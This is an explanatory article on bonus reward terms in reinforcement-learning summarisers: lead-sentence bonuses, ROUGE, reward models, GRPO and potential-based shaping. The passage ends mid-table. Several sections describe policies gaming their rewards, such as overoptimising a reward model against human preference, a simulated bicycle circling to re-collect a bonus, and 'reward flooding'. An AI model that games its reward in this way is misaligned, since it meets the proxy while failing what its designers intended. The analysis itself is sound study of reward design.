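# Hand-tuned bonus rewards in reinforcement-learning summarisers

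## How reinforcement learning trains a summariser, and where a bonus enters

A summariser is a program that turns a long document into a short one. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it. The program produces summaries, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main reward is a proxy for the summary's quality. Many designers add a bonus to it, a small hand-written term that rewards, for instance, a summary of the right length or sentences from the opening of the article.

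Suppose a newspaper trains a summariser on its archive and adds a small reward for each sentence taken from the top of an article. This works well on news because the top of a news story usually contains the main points. A year later, a town council runs the same program on its meeting minutes, which open with attendance and apologies and end with the vote. The summary lists who attended. The program is working as trained: it no longer computes any reward, but it still selects sentences the way it learned to on the archive, where nothing taught it to select from the last page.

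The council is invented, but kinds of document do differ in this way. In *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, Jung, Kang and Mentch (2019) compared nine collections of texts and found that position matters a great deal in news articles but not in academic papers or meeting minutes.

### One training episode

An extractive summariser picks sentences out of the document and joins them, while an abstractive one writes new text and may substitute, delete or reorder words. But an abstractive summariser can also copy heavily. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) point out that the best abstractive system in their comparison copied 85% of its four-word sequences from the source. So a reward for staying near the start of an article can matter for either kind.

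In both cases, training adjusts a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The extractive version is easier to follow, and Ryang and Abekawa (2012) set it out clearly in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their state consists of the summary so far, a record of the actions already taken, and a flag for whether the episode is over. The summary starts empty. An *insert* action adds one sentence from the source, and a *finish* action ends the episode. Every insert has a reward of zero. At the finish, the reward is the summary's full score if it is within the length limit (665 bytes in their experiments) and −1 if it is over.

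Take a five-sentence article. The policy inserts sentence 1, then sentence 4, then finishes, and the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.4. The algorithm now has to work out how much of the 0.4 to credit to each choice. Ryang and Abekawa's method keeps an estimate V of how good each state is, which it computes from 104 numbers that describe the summary: which of the hundred most prominent words it covers, how repetitive it is, how long, and so on. After each action the method measures how wrong the estimate was:

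error = reward + V(new state) − V(old state)

In the first episode every estimate is zero, so the two inserts produce no error and the algorithm learns nothing from them. At the finish the error is 0.4. The algorithm carries that error back to the features of every state in the episode and raises the estimated value of summaries that share those features. The policy favours actions that lead to states with high estimates, so it becomes a little more likely to build a similar summary next time. Ryang and Abekawa ran 300 episodes for each set of documents, gradually making the choices less random. The policy then built a final summary by taking, at every step, the action that led to the state with the highest estimate.

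That procedure starts afresh for every new set of documents. *Towards the Use of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Global Policy* (Mollá, 2017) instead trains a single neural network to handle unseen texts. The network goes through the sentences in order and decides whether to include each one. The reward is zero until the last decision, after which it is the score of the whole summary. The update averages the adjustments that would make each decision more likely and multiplies that average by the final score. A summary that scores 0.4 therefore reinforces its decisions twice as strongly as one that scores 0.2. Because the same score applies to every decision, including a useless sentence in a good summary is reinforced as much as including the sentence that made it good. The network learns to favour useful sentences only over many episodes.

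An abstractive summariser goes through the same loop with much smaller actions. Each action adds one token (a word or a piece of one), the state is the document plus the summary so far, and the score usually comes after the final token.

### What the main reward measures

For a long time the usual score was ROUGE, a family of measures that count word overlap between a summary and reference summaries written by people. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines the basic member, ROUGE-N, as a fraction:

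ROUGE-N = n-word sequences in the reference that the summary matches ÷ all n-word sequences in the reference

Lin's example uses the reference "police killed the gunman", which has four words and three adjacent word pairs. The candidate "police kill the gunman" matches three of the four words, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.75, and one of the three pairs ("the gunman"), for a ROUGE-2 of 0.33. The candidate "the gunman kill police" reverses who killed whom but gets the same two scores. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, which is still high for a summary that gets the facts backwards.

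Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, call ROUGE a rough proxy for summary quality. ROUGE agreed with human labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models without reinforcement learning, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from their best-trained models.

Their alternative was a reward model. Labelers saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. A network then learned to give each summary a number r, so that the preferred summary got the higher number, by minimising

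loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the network rates the two equally, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred summary two points ahead, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. Once trained, the network can score any number of new summaries without further human help, and that score becomes the main reward.

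A reward model is still an estimate, and a policy can find its weak spots. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some hard. Light training produced summaries that people liked better. Harder training produced summaries that the reward model scored ever higher and people liked less, until the two rankings ran in opposite directions. To hold the policy back, they subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from:

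R(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here y is a summary, π(y) is the probability the current policy gives it, π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a number the designers choose. With β at 0.05, a summary that has become ten times as likely since the start loses about 0.12 in reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to the summaries the reward model was trained on.

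The last piece of machinery is newer. Several summarisers from 2025 and 2026 use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of summaries of the same document and grades each against the others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, train a summariser for long illustrated documents this way. The quantity that drives the update is the group-normalised advantage:

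advantage = ( reward of this summary − group mean ) ÷ group standard deviation

Four summaries with rewards of 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42 get advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training makes the two above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. This fixes a flaw in the plain update, which reinforced every summary with a positive reward.

Because of this division, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. The effect of a reward term therefore depends on how much it varies within the group compared with the other terms, and hardly at all on its absolute size. For example, if four summaries of a document all have a main reward of 0.40 and two of them also get a bonus of 0.02, those two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the bonus provides the entire training signal for that document.

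### Where the bonus enters, and why designers want one

The total reward is a sum:

R(y) = M(y) + w · B(y)

M is the main reward, B is the bonus and w is the weight. Published summarisers often have several bonus terms. In *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), the main reward measures how well a system can answer questions from the summary alone, and three separately weighted terms cover adequacy, fluency and length. Zhang and colleagues give 0.5 to keyword coverage, 0.2 to agreement between text and images, and 0.15 each to ROUGE and length. ROUGE is conventionally the main reward but has one of the smallest weights here, so it is debatable whether the other terms should still be called bonuses. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) sets every weight to 1.0 in its GRPO runs. Because GRPO scores each summary relative to the others in its group,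 the reward that varies most within the group has most of the influence even when the weights are equal.

Designers have three main reasons for adding such terms, and a single bonus can serve more than one of them.

One is the delay before the reward arrives. In the five-sentence episode above, the algorithm learned nothing until the end. A bonus of 0.05 for inserting sentence 1 would have produced an error of 0.05 at the first step, giving the policy something to learn from immediately. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes adding rewards in this way as a long-established technique called reward shaping, used because end-of-episode scores are a weak signal and rewards for progress can speed up learning.

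Another reason is that the main reward leaves out something the designers care about. ROUGE gives a sentence with the facts the right way round a higher score than one with them reversed only if the word order happens to match better. The dialogue summariser in *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) therefore trains on ROUGE plus BERTScore (which compares texts by meaning rather than exact words), a length term, and a "principle reward" from a separate scoring model. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for covering the right topics with one for length. Zhang and colleagues put the most weight on keywords because missing key information was the most common failure in their preliminary experiments. This seems the best of the three reasons, as long as the designers have seen the failure and the new term measures it.

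A bonus also lets designers build in what they already know about where good summaries come from, instead of waiting for the policy to discover it. This is the main reason for giving a bonus to lead sentences, those at or near the start of the source.

### Why the start of the article is tempting

Journalists learn to write in an "inverted pyramid", with the most newsworthy facts first and the background after. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), annotators marked the sentences they found most important in 100 news articles. Nearly 60% of the important material was in the first third of the article, about 25% in the middle third and about 15% in the last. This supports designing a news summariser to favour lead sentences, though just over 40% of the important material comes after the first third.

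The same habit makes a very crude summariser hard to beat. The lead-3 baseline copies an article's first three sentences. Narayan and colleagues trained an extractive system with ROUGE as its reward and compared it with a similar baseline, which took three sentences from CNN articles and four from Daily Mail ones. On the combined test set, the trained system scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1 and the baseline scored 39.6. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries that came with the same news collection. They trained on Reddit posts partly because simple extractive baselines did poorly there.

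Narayan and colleagues also asked people to answer questions about 20 of the articles after reading only a summary. Readers of the trained system's summaries got 66% of the answers right, compared with 36% for readers of the baseline's. Twenty articles is a small sample, but the 30-point gap suggests a difference in quality that the 0.4-point gap on ROUGE doesn't reflect. A designer who relied only on ROUGE would conclude that a summary needs little beyond the article's opening, and might well build that conclusion into the reward.

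Ryang and Abekawa's 2012 score already favoured early sentences, and *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (2018) questions whether news summarisers learn to recognise important content or just find the start of the document. A lead bonus reinforces the bias towards early sentences that news data already encourages. *Neural Text Summarization* warns that such shortcuts would not carry over to books or legal documents, which do not put the most important information first as news articles do.

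In an invented example, the newspaper's program uses a bonus that counts the lead sentences in a three-sentence summary, with a weight of 0.05. For a news story, the first three sentences have a main reward of 0.40, and a rival summary from further down has 0.38. The bonus raises the first to 0.55 and leaves the order unchanged. For the council minutes, the first three sentences, which list attendance, have a main reward of 0.20, and the three that report the vote have 0.30. The bonus raises the attendance list to 0.35, so it wins. The sum reverses the main reward's order whenever the bonus favours the summary with the lower main reward and the weight times the difference in bonus exceeds the difference in main reward. Here that happens at any weight above about 0.033, and no run on the newspaper's archive would reveal it, because the archive contains no minutes.

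A bonus is useful only if it changes how the main reward ranks some summaries. For example, ROUGE-1 gives the same 0.75 to a true sentence about the gunman and a false one, so a bonus that broke the tie correctly would be an improvement. Yet Yang and colleagues caution that each added term also gives the policy something new to exploit. The combined reward should therefore be judged by whether it ranks summaries as the designers would. What they want from a summary is the intended objective, which neither ROUGE nor a reward model fully captures.

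## Writing the bonus down: the lead-sentence term in early summarisers

The newspaper's lead bonus is fictional, but the 2012 summariser of Ryang and Abekawa had a real one. They present their paper as the first to apply reinforcement learning to text summarisation. Their system summarises clusters of ten news articles on one topic, and the score it receives at the end of an episode is

score = 0.9 × (sum of Rel over the summary's sentences) − 0.1 × (sum of Red over all pairs of those sentences)

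Rel(sentence) = similarity to the whole cluster + 1 ÷ position in its own article

Red(pair) = similarity of the two sentences to each other

To measure similarity, the system turns each text into a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. It then takes the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Sentence positions start at 1, so the position term is 1 for an article's opening sentence, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth.

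The 0.9 is a trade-off between relevance and redundancy, which Ryang and Abekawa set using an earlier year's data. It multiplies both similarity and position. In the notation M + w · B, the main reward M is 0.9 times the similarities minus 0.1 times the redundancies, the bonus B is the sum of the 1/position terms, and the weight w is 0.9. But the formula has no separate setting for the bonus, so lowering the trade-off to 0.7 shrinks similarity and position together and leaves them equally weighted.

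### What a later sentence needs

An opening sentence with a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.9 × (0.2 + 1) = 1.08, while a tenth sentence with a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.63. The opening sentence scores higher even though the tenth is three times as similar to the cluster. On similarity alone, the tenth would have scored 0.54 and the opening sentence 0.18.

The break-even point follows directly. The k-th sentence beats an opening sentence only if

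similarity of the k-th + 1/k > similarity of the opening sentence + 1

so its advantage in similarity has to exceed 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for the second sentence, 0.67 for the third, 0.8 for the fifth and 0.9 for the tenth. The 0.9 in front of both sides has cancelled, which is why no choice of trade-off changes these numbers.

Similarity cannot go above 1, so many later sentences cannot outscore the opening sentence. If the opening sentence has a similarity of 0.2, the fifth sentence would need a similarity of 1 to tie with it, and every sentence after that would need more than 1. In general, the k-th sentence cannot match the opening sentence's score if the opening sentence's similarity is above 1/k.

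This compares sentences one at a time, but the policy builds a whole summary within 665 bytes, or roughly a hundred words, so a later sentence can benefit from being short. Two short sentences, each the tenth in its article, score 0.63 each, and their total of 1.26 beats one long opening sentence at 1.08 if they fit into the same space. But a cluster of ten articles has ten opening sentences, each with the full bonus, and a hundred words hold only four or five sentences of ordinary news prose, so the policy can fill the entire summary with opening sentences. A summariser that works on one article at a time can receive the full bonus only once.

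Several articles on one event often open with nearly the same sentence, and the redundancy term is too weak in this example to keep the repeats out. Suppose two openings each have a similarity of 0.3 to the cluster and 0.95 to each other. The first adds 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 to the score. The second adds 1.17 minus a penalty of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 1.075. The tenth sentence from the earlier example would add at most 0.63, even if it shared no words with anything already in the summary. The penalty grows with each further copy, because it forms a pair with every earlier one, but a fifth near-copy still adds 1.17 − 0.38 = 0.79, so the summary fills up with five versions of the same fact.

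Without the position term, the second near-copy would add only 0.27 − 0.095 = 0.175, and the tenth sentence would add 0.54. The redundancy term is therefore large enough to counter similarities of a few tenths, but too small to offset a fixed 0.9 for every opening sentence.

The 104 numbers the learning algorithm uses to describe a summary also include the sum of 1/position over its sentences, which is the bonus itself. The algorithm estimates a summary's value as a weighted sum of these numbers, so it can represent the bonus exactly with a single coefficient. No single number measures similarity to the cluster, so the algorithm has to approximate it from flags for individual words. The bonus is probably the easiest part of this reward to learn, although Ryang and Abekawa did not measure how quickly the system learned each part.

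### How the term travelled

Ryang and Abekawa took the formula from McDonald's 2007 paper *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, which used no reinforcement learning. McDonald compared ways of searching directly for the best-scoring set of sentences, and needed a score to search with. McDonald justified this one on the grounds that the criteria were simple and the test documents were news stories, where a preference for early sentences is a typical requirement. McDonald also called the scoring functions arbitrary and left their definition to domain experts.

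McDonald also warned that the relevance and redundancy scores need comparable scales, since otherwise the search will favour one over the other. The remedy was to replace each score with its distance from the average, in standard deviations. The 2012 formula does not rescale scores this way. Even if it did, position and similarity would keep their one-to-one ratio, because the formula adds them together before relevance could be rescaled.

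Two years later Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014), in *Fear the REAPER*, kept the position term and the 0.9 but replaced the similarity measure. Theirs counts overlapping word sequences, in the manner of ROUGE:

similarity = 1 × (single words) + 4 × (pairs) + 1 × (triples) + 1 × (sequences of four) + 1 × (longest common subsequence)

Each item in brackets is the share of the reference text's sequences that the sentence matches. The new measure has a maximum of 8 where the old one had a maximum of 1, but whether this makes the bonus much smaller in relative terms depends on what the sentence is compared with. The articles in this collection average 587 words, so if each word can match only once, a 20-word sentence covers about 0.3% of the words in a ten-article cluster, and the five items add up to less than 0.03. That is smaller than the gap in the position term between the fifth sentence (0.20)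 and the sixth (0.167). The real figure was probably higher, because Rioux and colleagues mention that single-word scores ran three to four times as high as pair scores, which suggests a more generous way of counting. Even so, similarity seems unlikely to outweigh a full point for an opening sentence.

The redundancy penalty changed in the other direction. When the same formula compares two sentences, an exact copy scores 8, so the deduction rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. That cancels most of the 0.9 that a duplicated opening sentence gets from its position. The swap therefore strengthened the weakest part of the old reward, though the paper discusses it only as a better measure of content.

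The new reward raised ROUGE-1 from 0.390 to 0.403 and ROUGE-2 from 0.095 to 0.114 on the 50 clusters that Ryang and Abekawa had used, with the same algorithm and features. Some gain was likely, since the reward now resembled the evaluation metric.

The paper's sample summary, on food shortages in North Korea, suggests what the policy learned to pick. Four of its six sentences report what somebody said on a named day of the week, the way a news agency story typically opens. Four of the six say that North Koreans are going hungry, and the last is a stray quotation about there being enough rice. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that favours openings, though one summary proves little and the paper does not give the sentences' positions.

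Rioux and colleagues also tried three learning algorithms, compared a reward at every step with a reward at the end, and built a version for summaries that answer a query. The query version gives 0.9 of the weight to similarity with the query and 0.1 to the old score, so the position term shrinks tenfold, as does the rest of that score. They also tested a new set of features that leaves out the sum of 1/position. ROUGE-1 was 0.4034 with the old features and 0.4026 with the new ones, but the latter figure is the best of ten runs that averaged 0.398, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect. More importantly, the comparison changes only the features available to the learning algorithm, since the reward contained the position term in both cases.

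### The same score as a starting guess

The term then turned up in systems that learn from readers. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, show a user pairs of summaries and ask which is better. Ten answers are too few to learn a reward from scratch, so they mix what they learn with a prior, a ready-made estimate of quality:

U(y) = (1 − β) × h(y) + β × w·φ(y)

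Here y is a summary and h is the prior. The learned part, w·φ(y), is a weighted sum of 200 numbers that record which word pairs the summary contains, and β sets the balance between it and the prior. The method section gives the 2012 and 2014 scores as examples of a prior. The experiments used the Ryang and Abekawa reward, with β at 0.5, so the reward in these runs included the position term.

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) describes an earlier version of the system, which uses the same prior but reduces its weight as answers come in, from 0.7 after 10 answers to 0.3 after 100. In the worked example, the prior scores the opening sentence 0.45 higher than the tenth when each is treated as a one-sentence summary. For the tenth to score higher overall, the learned part has to favour it by more than 1.05 after 10 answers, but by only 0.19 after 100. Reducing the bonus over time seems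 sensible, as it has most influence while the system knows least about the reader. However, the learned part contains only word pairs, so a reader who is tired of opening sentences cannot teach the system that directly, and can only prefer summaries whose words happen to come from further down.

The 2018 experiments also measured how good the prior is. Gao and colleagues drew 10,000 random summaries per cluster, ranked them by the prior, and compared that ranking with one based on ROUGE. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding ten answers from a simulated user who never made mistakes raised it to 0.37 with the best method of choosing pairs. When they used the ten answers without the prior, no method did better than the prior by itself.

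That last result is the closest this line of work comes to testing the position term, but it is a weak test. It removes similarity, position and redundancy together, so any of them could be the useful part. The 2019 trial with real readers has the same limitation. Seven people compared summaries from the mixed reward with summaries from the prior alone, for three clusters, and preferred the mixed version in 15 of 21 cases. This suggests that readers' answers improve on the heuristic, but it doesn't show which part of the heuristic needed improving.

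None of the four reinforcement-learning papers reports a run with the position term removed from the reward and everything else unchanged. McDonald's experiments on general summaries include a baseline without the redundancy term, but none without the position term. Gao and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to train the older algorithm for 3,000 episodes and produce a summary, so running this test on 50 clusters would have taken under half an hour. The only support for the term comes from the conventions of news writing, which are a reasonable basis for trying it on news but don't justify its size, a full point for every opening sentence.

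### Other hand-written terms

Most later designers leave position out of the reward and write down other properties they want. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* trains a system that selects words or short phrases from an article, and its total reward is

R = answers + γ × adequacy + α × fluency + β × length

- answers = average log-probability of the correct answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, given only the summary
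- adequacy = words shared with the reference ÷ words in the reference
- fluency = −(number of switches between selected and unselected words)
- length = −|share of words selected − 0.15|

The paper fixes β at twice α and finds α and γ by trying combinations. An extra phrase from the middle of the article causes two switches, one going in and one coming out, for a penalty of 2α. Selecting nothing misses the length target by 0.15, for a penalty of only 0.3α. The fluency and length terms alone would therefore favour an empty summary over almost any other, and the first two terms have to prevent that.

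This reward has no explicit term for position, but it still favours the opening. A phrase that begins with the article's first word needs no switch into selection, so its penalty is α, compared with 2α for a phrase from the middle. The input limit has a larger effect, and it restricts selection to the lead more strictly than most bonuses would. The system reads at most 400 words of each article, while articles average 761 words for CNN and 653 for the Daily Mail. Whatever the reward, the system cannot select anything from the last 361 words of an average CNN article, which is nearly half of the text.

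The reward in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* compares topics. A language model lists ten topic phrases for each news article and five for the summary, and a second model turns each phrase into a vector so that the system can compute similarities. For each article,

coverage = average, over the article's topics, of the best match among the summary's topics

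precision = average, over the summary's topics, of the best match among the article's topics

topic reward = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

and the final figure is the average over all articles. The length term is

length reward = exp( −|target length − actual length| ÷ target length )

A summary 50% over the target length gets 0.61, and one twice the target length gets 0.37. In early trials some summaries were five times the target length, which would get 0.02. The designers divide each term by its standard deviation on a sample of the training data, so that neither dominates just because it varies more, and then double the topic term.

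Unlike the position term, the topic reward has something close to a controlled test. Every reinforcement-learning run in the paper includes the length term, and one run replaces the topic reward with a reward model trained on human preferences. On news, the topic version scored 39.6 on ROUGE-1 and the preference version scored 33.1. Two authors also read 200 summaries to check whether the policy was simply repeating topic words, and did not find that it was.

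The same paper reports that an automatic measure of whether the sources support a summary's claims sometimes scored human-written summaries below machine-written ones. Some of the machine-written summaries closely followed the first paragraph of a source, which made each sentence easy to support. A designer who added that measure as a bonus for accuracy could unintentionally reward summaries for following the lead.

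The simplest reward of this kind is also the most recent, and it comes from a neighbouring task. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, train a model to write fuller answers to medical questions. For an answer of n words, the reward is

R = min(n/50, 1) + (different words ÷ n) + 0.3 if the answer contains a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark − 0.3 if n is below 5

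with a floor of 0.01. Any fifty different words followed by a full stop get the maximum of 2.3, whether or not they make sense. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward carries no information about medical correctness and that a long, varied and wrong answer could score well. They rely on the starting model's existing knowledge, and on a KL penalty, to keep the content sound.

After training, answers to 100 test questions grew from an average of 34 tokens to 63, and from 2.1 sentences to 4.6. The paper presents this as better structure, but much of the increase in sentences comes from the answers being longer. The average sentence shrank only from about 16 tokens to about 14, and the reward gives nothing for a second full stop.

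The printed formula also does not fit the reported training curve. An answer with the starting model's average length and word variety should score about 0.68 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.4. However, the paper reports average rewards of around 0.5 late in training and gives 1.3 as the approximate maximum. The program probably used a weight or a deduction that the formula leaves out. Readers can notice the mismatch only because the paper prints every term with its constants.

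## Choosing the form: which bonuses change the best summary

In the early summarisers, the policy keeps the lead bonus it earns, whatever constants the designer chooses. A designer can instead give a bonus while the policy builds the summary and subtract it at the end, so that the best summary stays the same however large the bonus is. The right form depends on what the bonus is for, and a mistake about when to give it can cause serious problems.

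### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap headed towards the goal and earned the reward again.

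*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. If every move towards the goal also gets a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back give (3 − 1) + (−1) = 1. The agent can repeat this pair without limit, so it never does better by finishing. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this. The pair then gives (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, the same as without the bonus.

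Ryang and Abekawa's summariser cannot collect the same bonus repeatedly, because it has no action that removes a sentence. A policy that edits a draft could do so by inserting a lead sentence for a bonus of 0.05, deleting it and inserting it again. Similarly, a policy that writes word by word can collect more bonuses by writing more, if each word or sentence earns one.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where they had language models write bonuses for small simulated puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", and one of their automatic checks flags runs where the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent solves fewer than 20% of the puzzles. They point out that giving a bonus only once stops it from accumulating but can still change which course of action is best.

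Their results also show why designers keep adding bonuses. On one puzzle, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time without a bonus and 97.6% of the time with a bonus that the language model had revised after short test runs. But on another puzzle, a bonus written in a single attempt lowered success from 64% to 38%.

### A bonus that cancels

Klassen's repair is a case of a general result, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from one state to the next, add

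F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are. At γ = 1, later rewards count in full. The theorem is that a policy is best with F added exactly when it is best without F.

The proof is short when γ = 1 and every episode ends. Suppose the policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, where the episode is over. The added rewards are

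[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)]

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every finished summary has a potential of zero, this leaves −Φ(s₀). All summaries of a given document start from the same s₀, the empty summary, so the bonuses shift their total rewards by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. As Klassen notes, the expected reward of every policy, including those that choose at random, also shifts equally, so nearly-best policies remain nearly best.

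All finished summaries must have the same potential, a condition that is easy to overlook. Zero is the simplest choice. Summaries end in many different states, and if each kept its own potential, the sum of the bonuses would favour those with high potentials. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm because every successful ride ends there.

Cutting episodes short causes a related problem. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, warn that training with a fixed horizon, as most systems do for practical reasons, biases this kind of shaping. A text generator usually has a maximum length. If the program stops a summary at that length and skips the finish step, the policy keeps any bonus it has collected, so the program should take the bonus back there too.

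Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward guarantees that the best policy stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potentials remain the only option even if the guarantee has to hold for a much smaller set of environments. A bonus of another form can still be harmless on a particular document, if the best summary's original reward exceeds that of every other summary by more than the bonus can make up. But the designer would have to know the size of that gap for every document the summariser will ever see.

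### The same lead bonus, kept and given back

Let γ = 1, and let the potential be 0.05 times the number of lead sentences in the summary, dropping to zero once the summary is finished. Inserting a lead sentence then adds 0.05 to the reward, inserting any other sentence adds nothing, and finishing subtracts 0.05 for each lead sentence in the summary. Here are both forms of the bonus for the two earlier summaries of the council minutes.

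| | Attendance list | Report of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sentences | 3 | 0 |
| Main reward | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Paid at the three inserts | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 | 0 |
| Paid at the finish, bonus kept | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **Total, bonus kept** | **0.35** | **0.30** |
| Paid at the finish, bonus given back | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Total, bonus given back** | **0.20** | **0.30** |

The attendance list scores highest with the kept bonus, while the vote scores highest with the other form. Inserts earn the same reward in both cases, so only the last step differs. On the news story from the same example, the opening scores highest under both forms, so the newspaper could use either one for years without noticing a difference.

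Raising the weight does not change the second result. At 0.50 per lead sentence, the attendance list would receive 1.50 along the way and lose 1.50 at the end, so its total would still be 0.20.

A potential-based bonus cannot express a real preference for lead sentences, because it is designed not to change the ranking of finished summaries. So the designers have to decide why they want lead sentences. If they want them for their own sake, perhaps because the newspaper's readers expect a summary to open the way the article does, that preference is part of the intended objective. ROUGE doesn't measure it, so a kept bonus is the right form. If they simply believe that good sentences tend to come early, the main reward already credits an early sentence when it is good, and a kept bonus adds more reward whether the sentence is good or not.

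Most lead bonuses are probably of the second kind, since the usual argument for them is about how journalists write, yet the early summarisers left them in the policy's total reward.

### What the head start is worth

A bonus that cancels can still speed up learning, because the policy gets feedback from its first insert instead of waiting for the finish.

Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward to come after taking an action in a state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner with no bonuses whose Q-values start out higher by the potential. So the lead bonus helps by acting as an initial guess that lead sentences are worth having, which the learner can then correct from experience.

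The correction takes time, though, and the theorem concerns the best policy, which a short training run may not find. A summariser that stops after 300 episodes could still favour the opening because it started there.

A potential Φ helps more the better it estimates the best total reward still obtainable from each state. If the estimate is exact, Klassen notes, the values left to learn are all zero and learning becomes easy. Ng and colleagues tested an approximation on a grid where an agent walks to a corner and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the corner divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. For a summariser, the equivalent potential estimates the final score that a partial summary can still reach. Counting lead sentences gives a crude estimate that is reasonable for news, but on council minutes it starts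 the learner off in the wrong direction and probably slows it down.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a method for converting bonuses that encourage exploration into potential-based form. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training. These tasks are much simpler than summarisation, but they test the idea directly.

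For many current summarisers, however, a true potential-based bonus would have no effect. GRPO, as the summarisers described earlier use it, gives each summary one total score and applies it to every word. If the bonus has cancelled by the end, that total differs from the main reward by at most a constant, and the advantages are the same as without the bonus. Only algorithms that use the rewards of individual steps can get the head start.

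This makes it possible to check a recent claim. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a chat assistant with GRPO and adds a learned bonus, multiplied by 0.3, to the reward model's score. The paper builds the bonus from differences in potential between successive tokens and argues that the best policy therefore stays the same. But the potential of the finished response is not set to zero. With γ = 1, the differences add up to

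potential of the finished response − potential of the prompt

The first of these depends on what the assistant wrote, so this is a kept bonus. The proof sketch treats the end state as independent of the policy, but the end state is the policy's own response.

The results also suggest that the bonus does not cancel. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses, GRPO scored 84.3% without the bonus and 90.8% with it. If the bonus had cancelled, the two training runs would have had the same advantages and differed only by chance. The improvement may well be real, but if so, it comes from a change in what the policy optimises, and the theorem does not rule out side effects from that change.

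### Paying the score, or the increase in the score

Some designers keep the content of the reward the same and change only when the policy receives it. Rioux and colleagues compared a delayed reward, which gives the summary's score once at the end, with an immediate reward, which gives the current summary's score after every action. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.398 with the delayed reward to 0.330 with the immediate one, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.360 to 0.300. Ten runs with the delayed reward all had ROUGE-1 scores between 0.393 and 0.403, so a drop this large is very unlikely to be noise.

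The immediate version changes the total reward as well as its timing. Suppose two summaries both fit the length limit. One has two long sentences that each add 0.50 to the score, and the other has five short sentences that each add 0.15.

| | Two long sentences | Five short sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Score paid at the finish only | 1.00 | 0.75 |
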